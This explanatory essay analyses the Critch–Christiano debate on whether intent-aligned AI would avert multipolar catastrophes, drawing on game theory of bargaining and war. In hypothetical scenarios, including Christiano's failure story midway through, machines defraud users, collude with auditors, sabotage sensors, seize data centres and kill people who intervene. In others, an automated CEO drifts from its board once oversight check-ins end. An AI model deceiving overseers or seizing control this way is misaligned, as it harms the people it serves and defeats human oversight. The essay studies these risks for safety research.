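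The retellings don't show that the production web is robust to alignment. They vary who automates what and when, but the machines never care whether their owners survive. A process can be robust to replacing its agents with similar ones and still depend on something all of them have in common. The restaurant group would still arrive if you replaced its members with other hungry people, but it might not set out if nobody were hungry. To show that the production web is robust to alignment, Critch would have to tell the story with aligned machines, which is roughly what Christiano asked him to do.

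### What the aligned chief executive would do

Kosoy had already commented that the story's machines didn't seem to be aligned with their owners. Critch asked whether Kosoy was inferring this from the bad ending or from a particular decision a machine had made. The question was fair, because if a bad ending is enough to prove misalignment, then the claim that alignment prevents disasters is true by definition.

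Christiano conceded that the story describes few individual decisions, but he thought it strongly suggested misalignment. In the story, each company's objective is roughly to maximise production, and its "true" objective is an opaque set of parameters left over from the early days of the software boom. He asked why a company aligned with its shareholders would have either objective. An aligned company would also automate fully, join the trading network and produce as efficiently as it could, but it would use the proceeds differently. If oxygen was running short, he would expect aligned machines to work as hard to secure oxygen for people as they did to secure electricity for factories. He also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't explain to the board where things were heading.

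Christiano then asked Critch what such a chief executive decides as its company stops benefiting humanity, and suggested two possibilities. One was that the aligned chief executives have handed over to unaligned ones, which would make the disaster an alignment failure after all. The other was that any company that does more for people loses to its rivals. In that case, he asked what exactly the company would have to give up, and why it couldn't accumulate resources much as its rivals do and let the shareholders decide how to use them.

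Critch's answer was closer to the second possibility. At first, he said, the automated chief executive has regular "alignment check-ins" with the board, which keep it in line with what the board wants but are slow, and the company becomes uncompetitive. So the board tells it to act without them. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement.

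Christiano replied that this machine is misaligned. He called a system that keeps you happy with each decision while drifting further from what you really want "a paradigm example" of the problem. He would expect such a system if researchers made no progress on alignment and companies used existing machine learning in the way Critch described. A machine that does good things only when you can check, and understands that its other actions will lead to your death, is clearly misaligned.

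The two were probably imagining different machines. One is trying to help but doesn't know everything the board wants, so check-ins inform it. If the board cancels them, this machine will make more mistakes, like the assistant who bought apples for someone who preferred oranges, but it will still know that the board members want to keep breathing. The other machine would do something else if check-ins didn't restrain it. Cancelling them may lead to a catastrophe, but this machine was never trying to do what the board wanted.

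One reader of the exchange suspected that Critch and Christiano disagreed about how hard the check-ins are. The machine looks only slightly misaligned to begin with if a small team can do a check-in in a couple of days, but badly misaligned if each one takes a large share of the effort that went into training it. The reader guessed that Critch had easy check-ins in mind, and that Christiano expected them to get much harder as machines became more capable.

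Critch and Christiano also used different standards for alignment. Critch called the chief executive highly aligned because it follows the board's instruction to go faster. Christiano's definition depends on what the board wants, in his idealised sense. Board members who say "go faster" presumably want to stay alive as well as get rich, so a machine that obeys the instruction but ignores the reason for it meets Critch's standard but not Christiano's. Christiano's standard makes it easier to argue that alignment would prevent the disaster, but it also makes alignment harder to achieve.

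Another commenter questioned whether companies serve their shareholders even now. A company usually tries to raise the value of its shares, which isn't the same as benefiting the people who own them. It might poison the town where a shareholder lives, exploit shareholders who are also its customers, or ruin a competitor whose shares they also own. An AI system that faithfully raised the share price could do all of these things. The system would be aligned if "the user" means the company, but not if it means a shareholder.

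### Alignment as a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. He preferred to treat it as a quantity, because researchers will find ways to increase alignment, not ways to guarantee that it is perfect. He warned against treating numbers very close to 1 as exactly 1. For example, 0.9999 to the power of a million is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, or practically zero, while 1 to any power is still 1.

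The arithmetic is right, but its relevance to AI depends on what the 0.9999 measures. If a machine makes a million decisions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, and one failure is enough to ruin everything, then the chance of survival is 0.9999 to the power of a million. That is almost zero, because we should expect 100 failures.

The answer changes a great deal if someone can catch and fix failures before they do lasting damage. The table covers the same million decisions, assuming failures are equally easy to catch.

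| Share of failures caught in time | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|
| None | About 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

It also matters whether failures are independent. Suppose a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of having a fatal flaw, and makes every decision well if it doesn't have the flaw. The chance that all million decisions go well is then 0.9999, and it would be the same for any number of decisions. And if failures are small and separate, their harms add up instead of multiplying. A hundred bad purchases in a million is a good record for a company.

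None of this makes the production web safe. Competition pushes all the companies in the same direction, which can be worse than independent errors. If a million decisions each move the world one step in a random direction, the steps mostly cancel out and the world typically ends up about 1,000 steps from where it started. If every step is in the same direction, it ends up a million steps away. So the calculation is a poor model of Critch's story, but his worry about small departures adding up doesn't depend on it.

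Critch mentioned one way the calculation could fail. Christiano might believe in a "basin of convergence", meaning that a system aligned well enough will correct its remaining faults and move towards perfect alignment. Critch doubted that such a basin was very wide, or that anyone could define it without considering the other parties a system has to bargain with.

Christiano was willing to treat alignment as a matter of degree, though he thought it was too messy to capture in a single number. But he denied that the machines in the story were close to fully aligned, because, he said, they know they could do something much better for their owners and don't care. In his view, the story is dangerous "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned".

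A reader offered an example that falls between the two positions. Two machines each give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and their competition makes the Earth uninhabitable. To see how this could happen, suppose, with invented numbers, that the world scores 2 on human values if neither machine grabs resources, 1 if one does, and 0 if both do. A machine that grabs resources gets 10 units. Each cell gives the first machine's total, which is 0.9 times the human score plus 0.1 times its own resources.

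| | Second machine holds back | Second machine grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First machine holds back | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| First machine grabs | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Each machine does better by grabbing, whatever the other does, so both grab and the human score falls to 0. Both also end up worse off by their own standards, with 1.0 instead of 1.8. Critch is right that a small fault can do a lot of damage, since here a weight of one tenth eliminated everything that humans value. But the fault is still misalignment, because a machine with these goals would grab even if it were alone, and one that cared only about the human score never would.

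The example also shows why "90% aligned" doesn't mean much. If the weight on human values were 0.92 instead of 0.9, both machines would hold back and nothing would go wrong. If we measured resources in units ten times as large, the same machines would have different weights. We can't tell how dangerous a system is from its degree of alignment unless we also know what the rest of its objective makes it do.

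### Whether competition wears human values away

Christiano's savings example was meant to show how slowly organisations that only want to acquire more would crowd out everyone else. The simple model behind the corrected figure also shows what the result depends on. Call the return on investment *r*. If the average actor saves 99% and you save 95%, the economy grows at a rate of 0.99*r* and your wealth at 0.95*r*. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, your share has been multiplied by

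10,000^(−0.04/0.99) ≈ 0.69.

To lose half your share, you would have to wait until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

But the result depends heavily on the size of the gap and on everyone earning the same return. The table uses the same model and assumes your wealth is too small to affect the average.

| How you differ from the average actor | Share you keep after 10,000-fold growth |
|---|---|
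| You save 95% instead of 99% | 69% |
| You save 99% but earn a return 10% lower | 40% |
| You save 99% but earn half the return | 1% |
| You save 25% instead of 99% | 0.1% |

The last row matters because it uses 25%, Christiano's own figure for the world's savings rate in 2021. If people kept spending three quarters of their income while machines saved nearly everything, people would lose almost their whole share but still be about ten times richer than before. That might be enough to buy goods that machines make cheaply, but not to outbid machines for land. Christiano considered whether a liveable environment could become very expensive compared with the whole economy, and found no version of this plausible. He also thought that keeping people safe and comfortable would cost little, which would let them save much more.

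He cited an argument about space colonisation to show how small the disadvantage could be. A civilisation that wants to create happy lives can expand almost as fast as one that only wants to expand, because it can delay creating those lives until it has reached the last available galaxies. Carrying the extra instructions might slow its probes by only a trillionth. People on Earth need food and air before then, though, so the argument works better for what they eventually want to do with their resources than for keeping them alive.

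Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early period, when several powers have transformative AI and those that ignore human values may quickly gain an advantage. This corresponds to the rows with lower returns in the table. Christiano asked where the advantage would come from. If unaligned AI is cheaper or easier to use than aligned AI, the source is an alignment problem. If the advantage comes from saving more or paying lower taxes, he thought it would build up too slowly to matter.

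Critch answered with his example of a subculture that puts efficient business first. Rivals copy it to keep up. He said that each of its advantages is too small to alarm regulators, but that the combined advantage isn't small.

Christiano asked why this subculture would outgrow people who care about human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch said that when such people try to gain influence, the easiest way will often be to copy the subculture's methods or invest in its companies, which spreads its way of doing things. The subculture's members also share a simple goal, which helps them work together, and they have reason to mislead everyone else about where things are going.

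Christiano replied that this explains how the subculture would keep its lead but not how it got one. He also doubted that its companies would cooperate unusually well, because each seeks its own profit. For example, an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them. Critch answered that companies can still agree on lower prices for each other when both gain. He thought the parts of a company best at such deals would be fast and simple, would care less about human existence than the company as a whole did, and would gradually take over. They did not resolve the disagreement.

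Christiano has the stronger argument here, because Critch never gave a concrete reason why caring about people should lower the return on an investment. Someone who buys shares in the fastest-growing company gets its return without sharing its goals. This protects shareholders only if the company eventually pays out, which depends on whom its machines are aligned with. Machines aligned with the shareholders will pay them, but if the machines are aligned with managers who want the company to grow forever, the shareholders may get nothing, and better alignment won't help them.

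### Christiano's own disaster story

In April 2021 Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he described as similar to Critch's in many ways. Outer alignment fails when the objective people use to train a system doesn't match what they really want. In this story the machines learn exactly what people train them to do, which is to produce results that humans will judge good in hindsight.

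Machines run factories, investments and defence. People soon can't follow what the machines are doing, so they judge them by results. Early failures are easy to notice. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look fine. People respond by penalising any fraud they later discover and by adding more audits, cameras and other sensors.

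This works for years, and people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. But machines now build the sensors, and the whole system's only real purpose is to make sure nobody ever reports a problem. Some AI watchdogs can always produce a frightening warning, others always report that everything is fine, and people can't tell which to believe. In the end, machines sabotage the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with images of good news for ever. They stop or kill any humans who try to intervene.

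Christiano didn't think this scenario was the most likely way for things to go wrong. In it, he assumed that alignment was harder and society more competent than he actually expected. He also expected that people would have more time to solve the problem than they do in the scenario, and that machines would help them solve it.

When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano said all of them were. In his view, the adviser knows that its client will eventually be unhappy about the Ponzi scheme, and aligned watchdogs would explain the risk honestly and suggest ways to avoid it. He saw no machine that was trying to help people but failing because of how it interacts with the others.

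Competition also matters in this story. For a long time people could still shut everything down, but a country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. Christiano accepted that better institutions, a deal made in advance or a competent world government might also have prevented the disaster. Calling it an alignment failure means only that aligned machines would have prevented it.

Critch calls the machines in his story aligned in some sense, while Christiano calls his misaligned. One reader thought the stories differed only in this wording, but the machines also behave differently. Christiano's machines deliberately blind people, which is hard to imagine a machine doing if it is trying to help. Critch's machines use up things people need while producing something else, as human companies already do on a smaller scale. Critch's story is therefore easier to retell with aligned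 machines, though he didn't do so in the post.

In the discussion under Christiano's story, Critch wrote of a "confused expectation" that solving alignment would be enough, on the technical side, to avert existential risk from AI. Christiano replied that this wasn't his view of intent alignment, and that AI progress creates or worsens many existential risks besides misalignment. But he did think intent alignment was enough to avoid the concern raised by the production web story. He made this explicit scenario claim in the same reply in which he denied the guarantee claim.

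### What remains once the definition is fixed

Critch described several different disasters in the post and the comments. The table adds a version in which the machines are aligned and the board knows what is coming.

| Version of the story | Is the AI intent-aligned? |
|---|---|
| Machines pursue production whether or not their owners benefit | No |
| The machine obeys an order to stop checking in, then does things it knows the board would hate | Yes if alignment means following instructions, no on Christiano's definition |
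| The machine explains the danger, and the board goes ahead to keep up with its rivals | Yes |
| The machine's owners don't mind if humanity dies out | Yes |

The post fits the first row best, and Christiano's claim about the scenario is right for that version. Only the second row's classification depends on the definition used. On Christiano's definition, the first two rows describe alignment failures and the last two do not.

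The case in the third row is plausible. Suppose there are 1,000 companies with one owner each, and every company can earn an extra $1 million by using a process whose pollution costs each of the 1,000 owners $10,000. An owner gains $990,000 by using it, whatever the others do. If they all use it, each earns an extra $1 million but loses $10 million to pollution. An aligned AI chief executive would explain this to its owner and recommend a law against the process, but until the law exists, the owner still earns more by using it. With larger damages, the same incentives could lead to extinction. Christiano's objection that an aligned machine would warn its owner doesn't rule this out, because the owners already know. The outcome depends on whether they, their governments or their machines can make an agreement.

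Aligned machines can also fail because they are incompetent. Critch's post includes a "flash war", in which two countries threaten to annihilate each other if attacked and a faulty warning system starts the war. A commenter retold it with machines that mostly try to do what their governments want. The governments overestimate the machines' military judgement, and the machines sincerely recommend hair-trigger threats. Shulman, who thought good alignment would basically block Critch's stories, found this version implausible. He expected that AI powerful enough for leaders to hand it such decisions would be reasonably good at forecasting the danger. The commenter thought leaders might trust a machine with military decisions because it had done well at other things.

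Critch and Christiano still disagreed about how much sacrifice it would take to preserve human values, an empirical question that no definition of alignment will settle. Critch expected the sacrifice to be large by default, because competitors would fail to coordinate. Christiano thought it would be extremely small unless alignment itself turned out to be hard.

Critch and Christiano agreed more about companies, which both thought might use AI that was good enough to sell but didn't keep people safe. Critch predicted that companies would deploy AI once it was reliable enough to protect each user's competitive position, which is a lower standard than preserving humanity. Christiano worried that customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, so commercial pressure might not make the systems safe. Christiano would call using such systems an alignment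 failure. Critch said that each part of the production web was aligned well enough for people to let it keep running, but that the web as a whole was misaligned with human culture.

By 2024 Critch put more weight on what people want. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he describes "industrial dehumanization", in which companies gradually automate enough industries to sustain an economy without humans, and humanity dies out as a result. He expects this because he thinks a significant and increasingly powerful fraction of people will be "okay with that". Those people would get what they wanted from their machines, so the machines would be aligned by Christiano's definition. If everyone is dead by 2035, though, Critch thinks loss of control of AI is the more likely cause.

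## Whether aligned AI systems would reach agreements on their users' behalf

The 1,000 polluting companies could all escape their trap by agreeing on a law. But they may not agree, even if each owner's AI system serves its owner faithfully and explains the danger. In 2021, Critch said that being highly aligned wouldn't by itself make his automated chief executive succeed at bargaining with other companies, and Christiano definitely agreed.

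Christiano and Critch disagreed about whether AI changes the coordination problem. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AI systems would have coordination problems much like those people have. Critch thought the problem was different in kind for AI systems, or at least tied to existential risk in a distinctive way, though he accepted parts of Christiano's answer. If Christiano is right, existing theory about why people and states fail to agree is a good guide to how aligned AI systems could fail to agree.

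According to that theory, bargaining can fail because one side knows something the other can't check, or because someone can't commit to keeping a promise. Even a deal that works for everyone who signs it can hurt people who had no part in it.

### The deal both sides should prefer

War is a useful test case because it is so wasteful. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when both sides know in advance that fighting will harm them. They could avoid that harm by dividing the prize according to their chances of winning it.

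In his example, two parties are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning everything. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, if A wins a fight with probability *p*, and fighting costs A and B the fractions *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer any split that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. Such a split always exists if fighting costs something.

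The result assumes that neither side enjoys gambling and that they can divide the prize. Some prizes, such as a throne, look indivisible, but the parties can usually pay each other, trade one issue for another or draw lots. Fearon mentions Mafia families who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. He sets aside leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer for it, although he thinks such leaders matter a great deal in practice. An AI aligned with such a leader might help start the war.

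The two sides may still fail to reach a deal if they disagree about the odds. If both are certain of winning the $100, each expects $80 from a fight, and no split gives both that much. Such disagreements can come from wishful thinking, the difficulty of forecasting a war, or secrets. A capable and honest adviser should help with the first two by correcting a general's optimism and working through a complicated forecast, but it can't tell its user what the other side is hiding.

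### Faithful agents that fight 40% of the time

A small example shows how much harm private information can do. A and B are disputing a prize worth 100, and a fight costs each of them 10. A is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 40% chance. A knows which, but B knows only that there is a 60% chance that A is weak. Each side has a faithful AI agent. B's agent makes one offer, and A's agent either accepts it or fights.

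A fight is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to a strong A and 40 − 10 = 30 to a weak one, so A's agent accepts any offer worth at least as much as fighting.

| B's offer to A | What B gets if A is weak | What B gets if A is strong | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 (A accepts) | 40 (A accepts) | 40 |
| 30 | 70 (A accepts) | 20 (A fights) | 50 |
| Less than 30 | 50 (A fights) | 20 (A fights) | 38 |

An offer between 30 and 60 is worse for B than an offer of 30, because it gives a weak A more than it needs to accept and a strong A still fights. B's agent therefore offers 30, and the two sides fight when A is strong, which is 40% of the time. Each fight wastes 20, so the average loss is 8.

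B's agent knows the exact probability of a fight and accepts the risk because the more favorable settlement is worth it on average, so a fight can happen without anyone making a mistake. Fearon shows that this is true under very broad conditions, as long as the side making the demand can't learn the other's secret and doesn't have too much to lose from fighting.

If B could verify A's strength, B's agent would offer 60 to a strong A and 30 to a weak one. Either type of A would accept, so there would be no fights, and B's average would rise from 50 to 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58.

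A's agent can't convince B just by saying that A is strong, because a weak A would want B to believe the same thing. If B took A's word for it, a weak A could get 60 instead of 30 by calling itself strong, so an agent that only tries to do what its user wants will bluff if its user wants the larger share. B's agent knows this and ignores the claim, even when it's true. Fearon proves that announcements a side can make without losing anything don't change the risk of war, except in odd cases where the other side picks its demands at random.

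Something like this happened in July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

### Honesty and proof

An agent that never lied to anyone would solve the problem in the example, but intent alignment doesn't require that much honesty. The advisers in Shulman's argument are honest with the governments they serve. He doesn't say what they would tell a rival government, and their own governments might want them to bluff.

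Users may also have good reasons to avoid agents that always tell the truth. Suppose A is weak with probability 0.3 instead of 0.6. The low offer is now worth only 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 20 = 35 to B, so B's agent offers 60 to everyone and there are no fights. A weak A gets twice what it would get if B knew it was weak. An agent that had to reveal A's strength would therefore lower A's average payoff by 0.3 × 30 = 9.

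Proof works better than talk if a strong party has a reason to provide it. In the original example, a strong A gets 60 whether it proves its strength or fights, so it has no reason to provide proof. If B promises 65 to any A that proves it is strong, a strong A gains 5 and B gets 35 instead of 20. B can then infer that an A that stays silent is weak.

A state can also weaken its position by proving its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't simply tell the Russians this, because they would have had no reason to believe it and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

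In the example, suppose that showing B the evidence cuts a strong A's chance of winning from 70% to 60%. A fight is then worth only 50 to A, so B needs to offer only 50. A does better by keeping the evidence secret and fighting, which is worth 60. B's promise of 65 would help only if something forced B to keep it.

Machines might do better than the diplomats of 1904, because a program that both sides trusted could inspect A's plans and report only the odds. Kosoy's suggestion that uncooperative AI systems could turn themselves into cooperative ones also needs this kind of verification. But both sides would have to be sure that the program was sound and that A had shown it everything, and a weak A has a reason to prevent that.

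### Why free haggling still loses some deals

Bargaining can also fail when nobody is threatening anybody. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them, but has only a range of possibilities for the other. A perfect procedure would satisfy three conditions:

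- neither side gains by lying about its value, provided the other is honest
- neither side expects to lose by taking part
- the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller, and only then.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do all this without outside money if the two ranges overlap and every value within each range is possible. The proof covers any kind of bargaining, with any number of rounds. Whatever strategies the parties would use in a negotiation, they could instead tell a mediator their true values and let the mediator play those strategies for them. The result would be the same, so it's enough to show that no mediator can succeed.

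A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer only what the object is worth to the seller and paying the seller what it is worth to the buyer, because neither's report would then affect their own price. But the mediator would lose the difference between the two values on every sale. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, the mediator would need an average subsidy of about $16.67, equal to the average gain from trade.

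Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure for these values completes a sale only when the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. In one procedure that achieves this, both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. A seller who values the object at $40 does best to ask for about $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 does best to offer about $48.33. The offer is below the asking price, so they don't trade, although a sale would have been worth $20 to them in total.

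The theorem matters for Krier's proposal, in which AI agents make bargaining take very little time or money. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that some deals that would benefit both sides fail even when bargaining takes none. Faster, more patient agents can't remove this loss, because it comes from each side's incentive to misstate what the item is worth to it.

In the $0 to $100 example, though, the parties still get about 84% of the possible gains, because the roughly 44% of worthwhile sales that fail are the ones with the smallest gains. The theorem therefore refutes the idea that aligned agents would find every good deal, but it gives no reason to think they would miss most of them.

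Changing the assumptions can also remove the loss. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's can only be 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that a dollar matters equally to people however much money they have, and assume instead that people want the object more as they get richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if people's preferences don't depend too strongly on their private information. The theorem also wouldn't apply to agents that could prove how much their users value the object, instead of merely reporting it.

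### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides with no secrets can still fail to agree if they can't rely on each other's promises. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot, and being honest about what they want doesn't help.

States have this problem if attacking first gives a big enough advantage. Suppose again that the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting, whoever wins. A wins 70% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if B does. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 70 − 10 = 60. B wins 60% of the time if it attacks first, so it needs at least 60 − 10 = 50. Together they need 110, but there is only 100 to divide. If they attacked at the same moment with equal chances of winning, each would expect only 40, so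 both would prefer an even split. But A would expect 60 from breaking the split and attacking first. In general, no peaceful split is stable if attacking first, rather than being attacked first, raises a side's chance of winning by more than the total lost to fighting as a share of the prize.

Fearon doubts that this extreme case is common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought striking first was very important, they didn't reason that one side would always want to attack. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make war more likely by leaving fewer acceptable deals, so the other obstacles are harder to overcome.

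He considers preventive war more common. Suppose the prize now yields 100 every year and both sides value each year at 90% of the year before, so the whole prize is worth 1,000. A war costs each side 100 once. A's chance of winning is 40% this year but will be 70% from next year on.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500. If it waits a year, fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = 200, so A can then push B down to 20 a year. Even if A lets B have the whole prize this year, waiting is worth 100 + 0.9 × 200 = 280 to B, so an honest adviser that serves B alone should recommend war.

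Both sides would prefer a permanent split of 40 a year for A and 60 for B to a war now. The split would be worth 400 to A and 600 to B, compared with 300 and 500 from war. But A can't commit to accepting 40 once it is strong enough to demand 80. So B fights now to avoid having to accept a worse settlement later, even if it doesn't fear that A will attack.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this to a state that is about to develop superintelligence. It argues that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk that a rival will attack before the state succeeds. Alignment could increase that risk, because a rival has more to fear from a superintelligence that reliably does what its owner wants.

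Fearon points out that a rising state may want to give away or limit its new strength so that others don't attack it. A country ahead in AI might share access to its systems or slow down, if others could check that it had. AI could also make promises more reliable. Critch gave the example of smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. The escrow deposit that made both racing firms careful is a contract of this kind, but it works only if someone can hold the deposit. Rival states would need a deposit valuable enough to deter an attack and a holder that neither of them could coerce.

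### Flash War

AI systems that can commit their owners to promises can also commit them to threats. In Critch's flash war, the two countries each make threats in the hope of deterring an attack. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two versions of the war, and everyone dies in both. In one, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, human officers watch the screens under public orders to retaliate. Critch accepts that better detectors would make this outcome less likely, but he thinks the practice of answering major threats with major threats is also an essential part of the cause.

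The commenter who retold the story with mostly intent-aligned machines was challenging Shulman's argument that honest AI advisers would warn leaders in time. These machines are less competent than the leaders believe, but they hide nothing. They tell the leaders about the automatic threats and, in good faith, persuade them that the threats won't lead to disaster. When something triggers the threats, either the war moves too fast for people to intervene, or people decide the machines are still their best chance. Each side's machines remain unsure how far the other side will go, and they keep fighting until civilisation can't recover.

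Another game shows how a sincere adviser could get this wrong. Two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and a war would now do 100 worth of damage to each. Each can stay flexible or visibly commit to fighting automatically unless it gets 60. The table gives the first country's payoff, assuming each is equally likely to win a war.

| | Rival stays flexible | Rival commits |
|---|---|---|
| First country stays flexible | 50 | 40 |
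| First country commits | 60 | −50 |

Committing is the better choice if the chance that the rival also commits is below 10%. Suppose the adviser estimates that chance at 5% when it is really 30%. It calculates an expected value of 54.5 for committing and 49.5 for staying flexible, so it recommends committing. The true expected values are 27 for committing and 47 for staying flexible. If both countries' advisers make the same error, both countries commit and war is certain.

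Shulman accepted that bargaining problems could still lead to mutual destruction. But he expected AI with that much power to be better at forecasting, and thought it should be able to tell its users how likely that outcome was.

A good forecast helps when the cost of war is high. In the earlier example with the strong and weak A, B's agent knew the exact risk and took it anyway, because a fight cost each side only 10. If we raise that cost above 22.5, B does better with the safe offer, and the fights stop. In the game with automatic threats, accurate advisers do far better than ones that share the same error, but they might not eliminate war. If each country commits 10% of the time, neither can do better by changing its strategy, and they go to war in 1% of their disputes.

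The commenter was less sure that leaders would know how good their machines were at forecasting. Success in other areas might mislead them, and competition could make them deploy a system before anyone had tested it thoroughly. Governments have also trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders could judge the machines correctly, this might be only because research on cooperation between AI systems had already succeeded. That research might have provided realistic simulations, ways to examine how a system reasons about its rivals, and norms for resolving conflicts. The power to take back control would not be enough either, because leaders might not want to use it during a fast war.

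Another reader, who shared Shulman's comparison with nuclear deterrence, took some comfort from the fact that the world has had many nuclear near misses but no nuclear war between the superpowers. This suggests that something makes the worst outcome much less likely. Human hesitation was part of the reason. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false, and automatic retaliation would not allow for that kind of judgment.

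The commenter's version is coherent, so intent alignment alone doesn't rule out a flash war. But that version doesn't refute Shulman's argument, which assumes superintelligent advisers. The danger is greatest if leaders trust machines with these decisions before they are good enough to make them.

### People who are not at the table

A successful bargain can still be bad for everyone outside it. In the fastest version of Critch's production web, three automated organisations are covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a conflict, they agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. This is a success by Fearon's standard, because the deal spares the three rivals the losses of fighting. But humans aren't a party to the deal, and they die out.

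Those organisations aren't serving human users, so the story doesn't show what aligned agents would do. Critch's post also quotes a 2020 essay from the research group AI Impacts, in which an AI system helps a man called Bob. Bob gets a great business, the AI gets the future, and the rest of the world is worse off. Critch offers this as a case of AI that does what its users want, but the essay calls the AI misaligned.

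Aligned agents could make the same kind of deal. Suppose two firms can each gain 10 from a joint project that costs each of 1,000 neighbours 0.05. The firms would gain 20 in total and the neighbours would lose 50. If the firms' owners don't care about the neighbours, their agents will sign. If the neighbours have agents too, those agents can offer the firms 22 to drop the project, with each neighbour paying 0.022. Krier hopes for this kind of agreement.

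Bargaining through AI agents works only if the people affected have an agent and something to offer. Future generations have neither, and people who have lost their income and political influence may have little to offer. Whether their interests are protected would depend on how much the users who are bargaining care about them, or on laws that the agents have to obey. Better bargaining among powerful people would not help these groups by itself, and could make them easier to ignore.

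### Testing this with present AI agents

Experiments with groups of current AI agents, like the ones Großmann collected, are only partial evidence of whether aligned agents would reach agreements, because nobody has established that the models are intent-aligned. A group may do badly because its agents served their users badly, or because the situation led to a bad outcome even though they served their users well. Current models may also be much worse negotiators than the systems Shulman and Kosoy had in mind.

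A more direct test would measure how well each agent served its own user separately from how well the group did. Researchers could, for example, give agents the roles of A and B in the dispute over 100 and compare them with the faithful agents in the calculation. If the agents fought whenever A was strong, and verified disclosure stopped the fights, then secrecy about A's strength would be the cause. If they kept fighting when both sides knew the odds and could enforce a settlement, the agents would be failing their users.

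## Whether the dispute is about where researchers should put their effort

Researchers who run tests like these could work on intent alignment instead. Critch thought an additional researcher would usually do more good on problems with many parties, while Christiano and Shah leaned towards alignment. All three deny that alignment guarantees a good outcome. They disagree mainly about which work should take priority, and their answers depend on further disagreements about how companies behave and what computer scientists can do for institutions.

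### Why Critch would send the next researcher elsewhere

Critch argued in 2020 that companies will pay for alignment anyway, because they can't sell products that don't do what customers want. He thought an advance in alignment therefore mostly lets them release powerful systems sooner, which leaves society less time to agree on treaties about their use. He called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety", apart from what researchers learn by making them.

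He had felt a similar worry before. In 2011, some months after a presentation by the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, he came to believe that deep learning would probably take off and create a need for a lot of alignment work. By 2020 he expected alignment to take off too, and to create a need for work on fitting AI into society. Many alignment researchers thought that work was redundant or premature.

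Critch wanted computer scientists to prepare for what he called governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to meet requirements such as being fair or not causing extinction. Lawmakers rarely require something that looks impossible. Companies can dismiss a demand as unreasonable if the necessary technique is ten years away, but this is harder once researchers have published a partial solution.

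He scored ten research areas on this basis, calling the scores "entirely subjective". The scores are out of 10, and a higher neglect score means an area gets less attention than it should.

| Research area | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Forecast neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what their AI does | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
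| Interpretability | How trained models reach their decisions | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for turning many people's preferences into a group decision | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines behave together | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Keeping AI from doing damage on the way to a goal | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
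| Agent foundations | Basic theory of agents and decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI agents that interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want in a form AI can act on | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keeping AI reliable in conditions unlike its training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |

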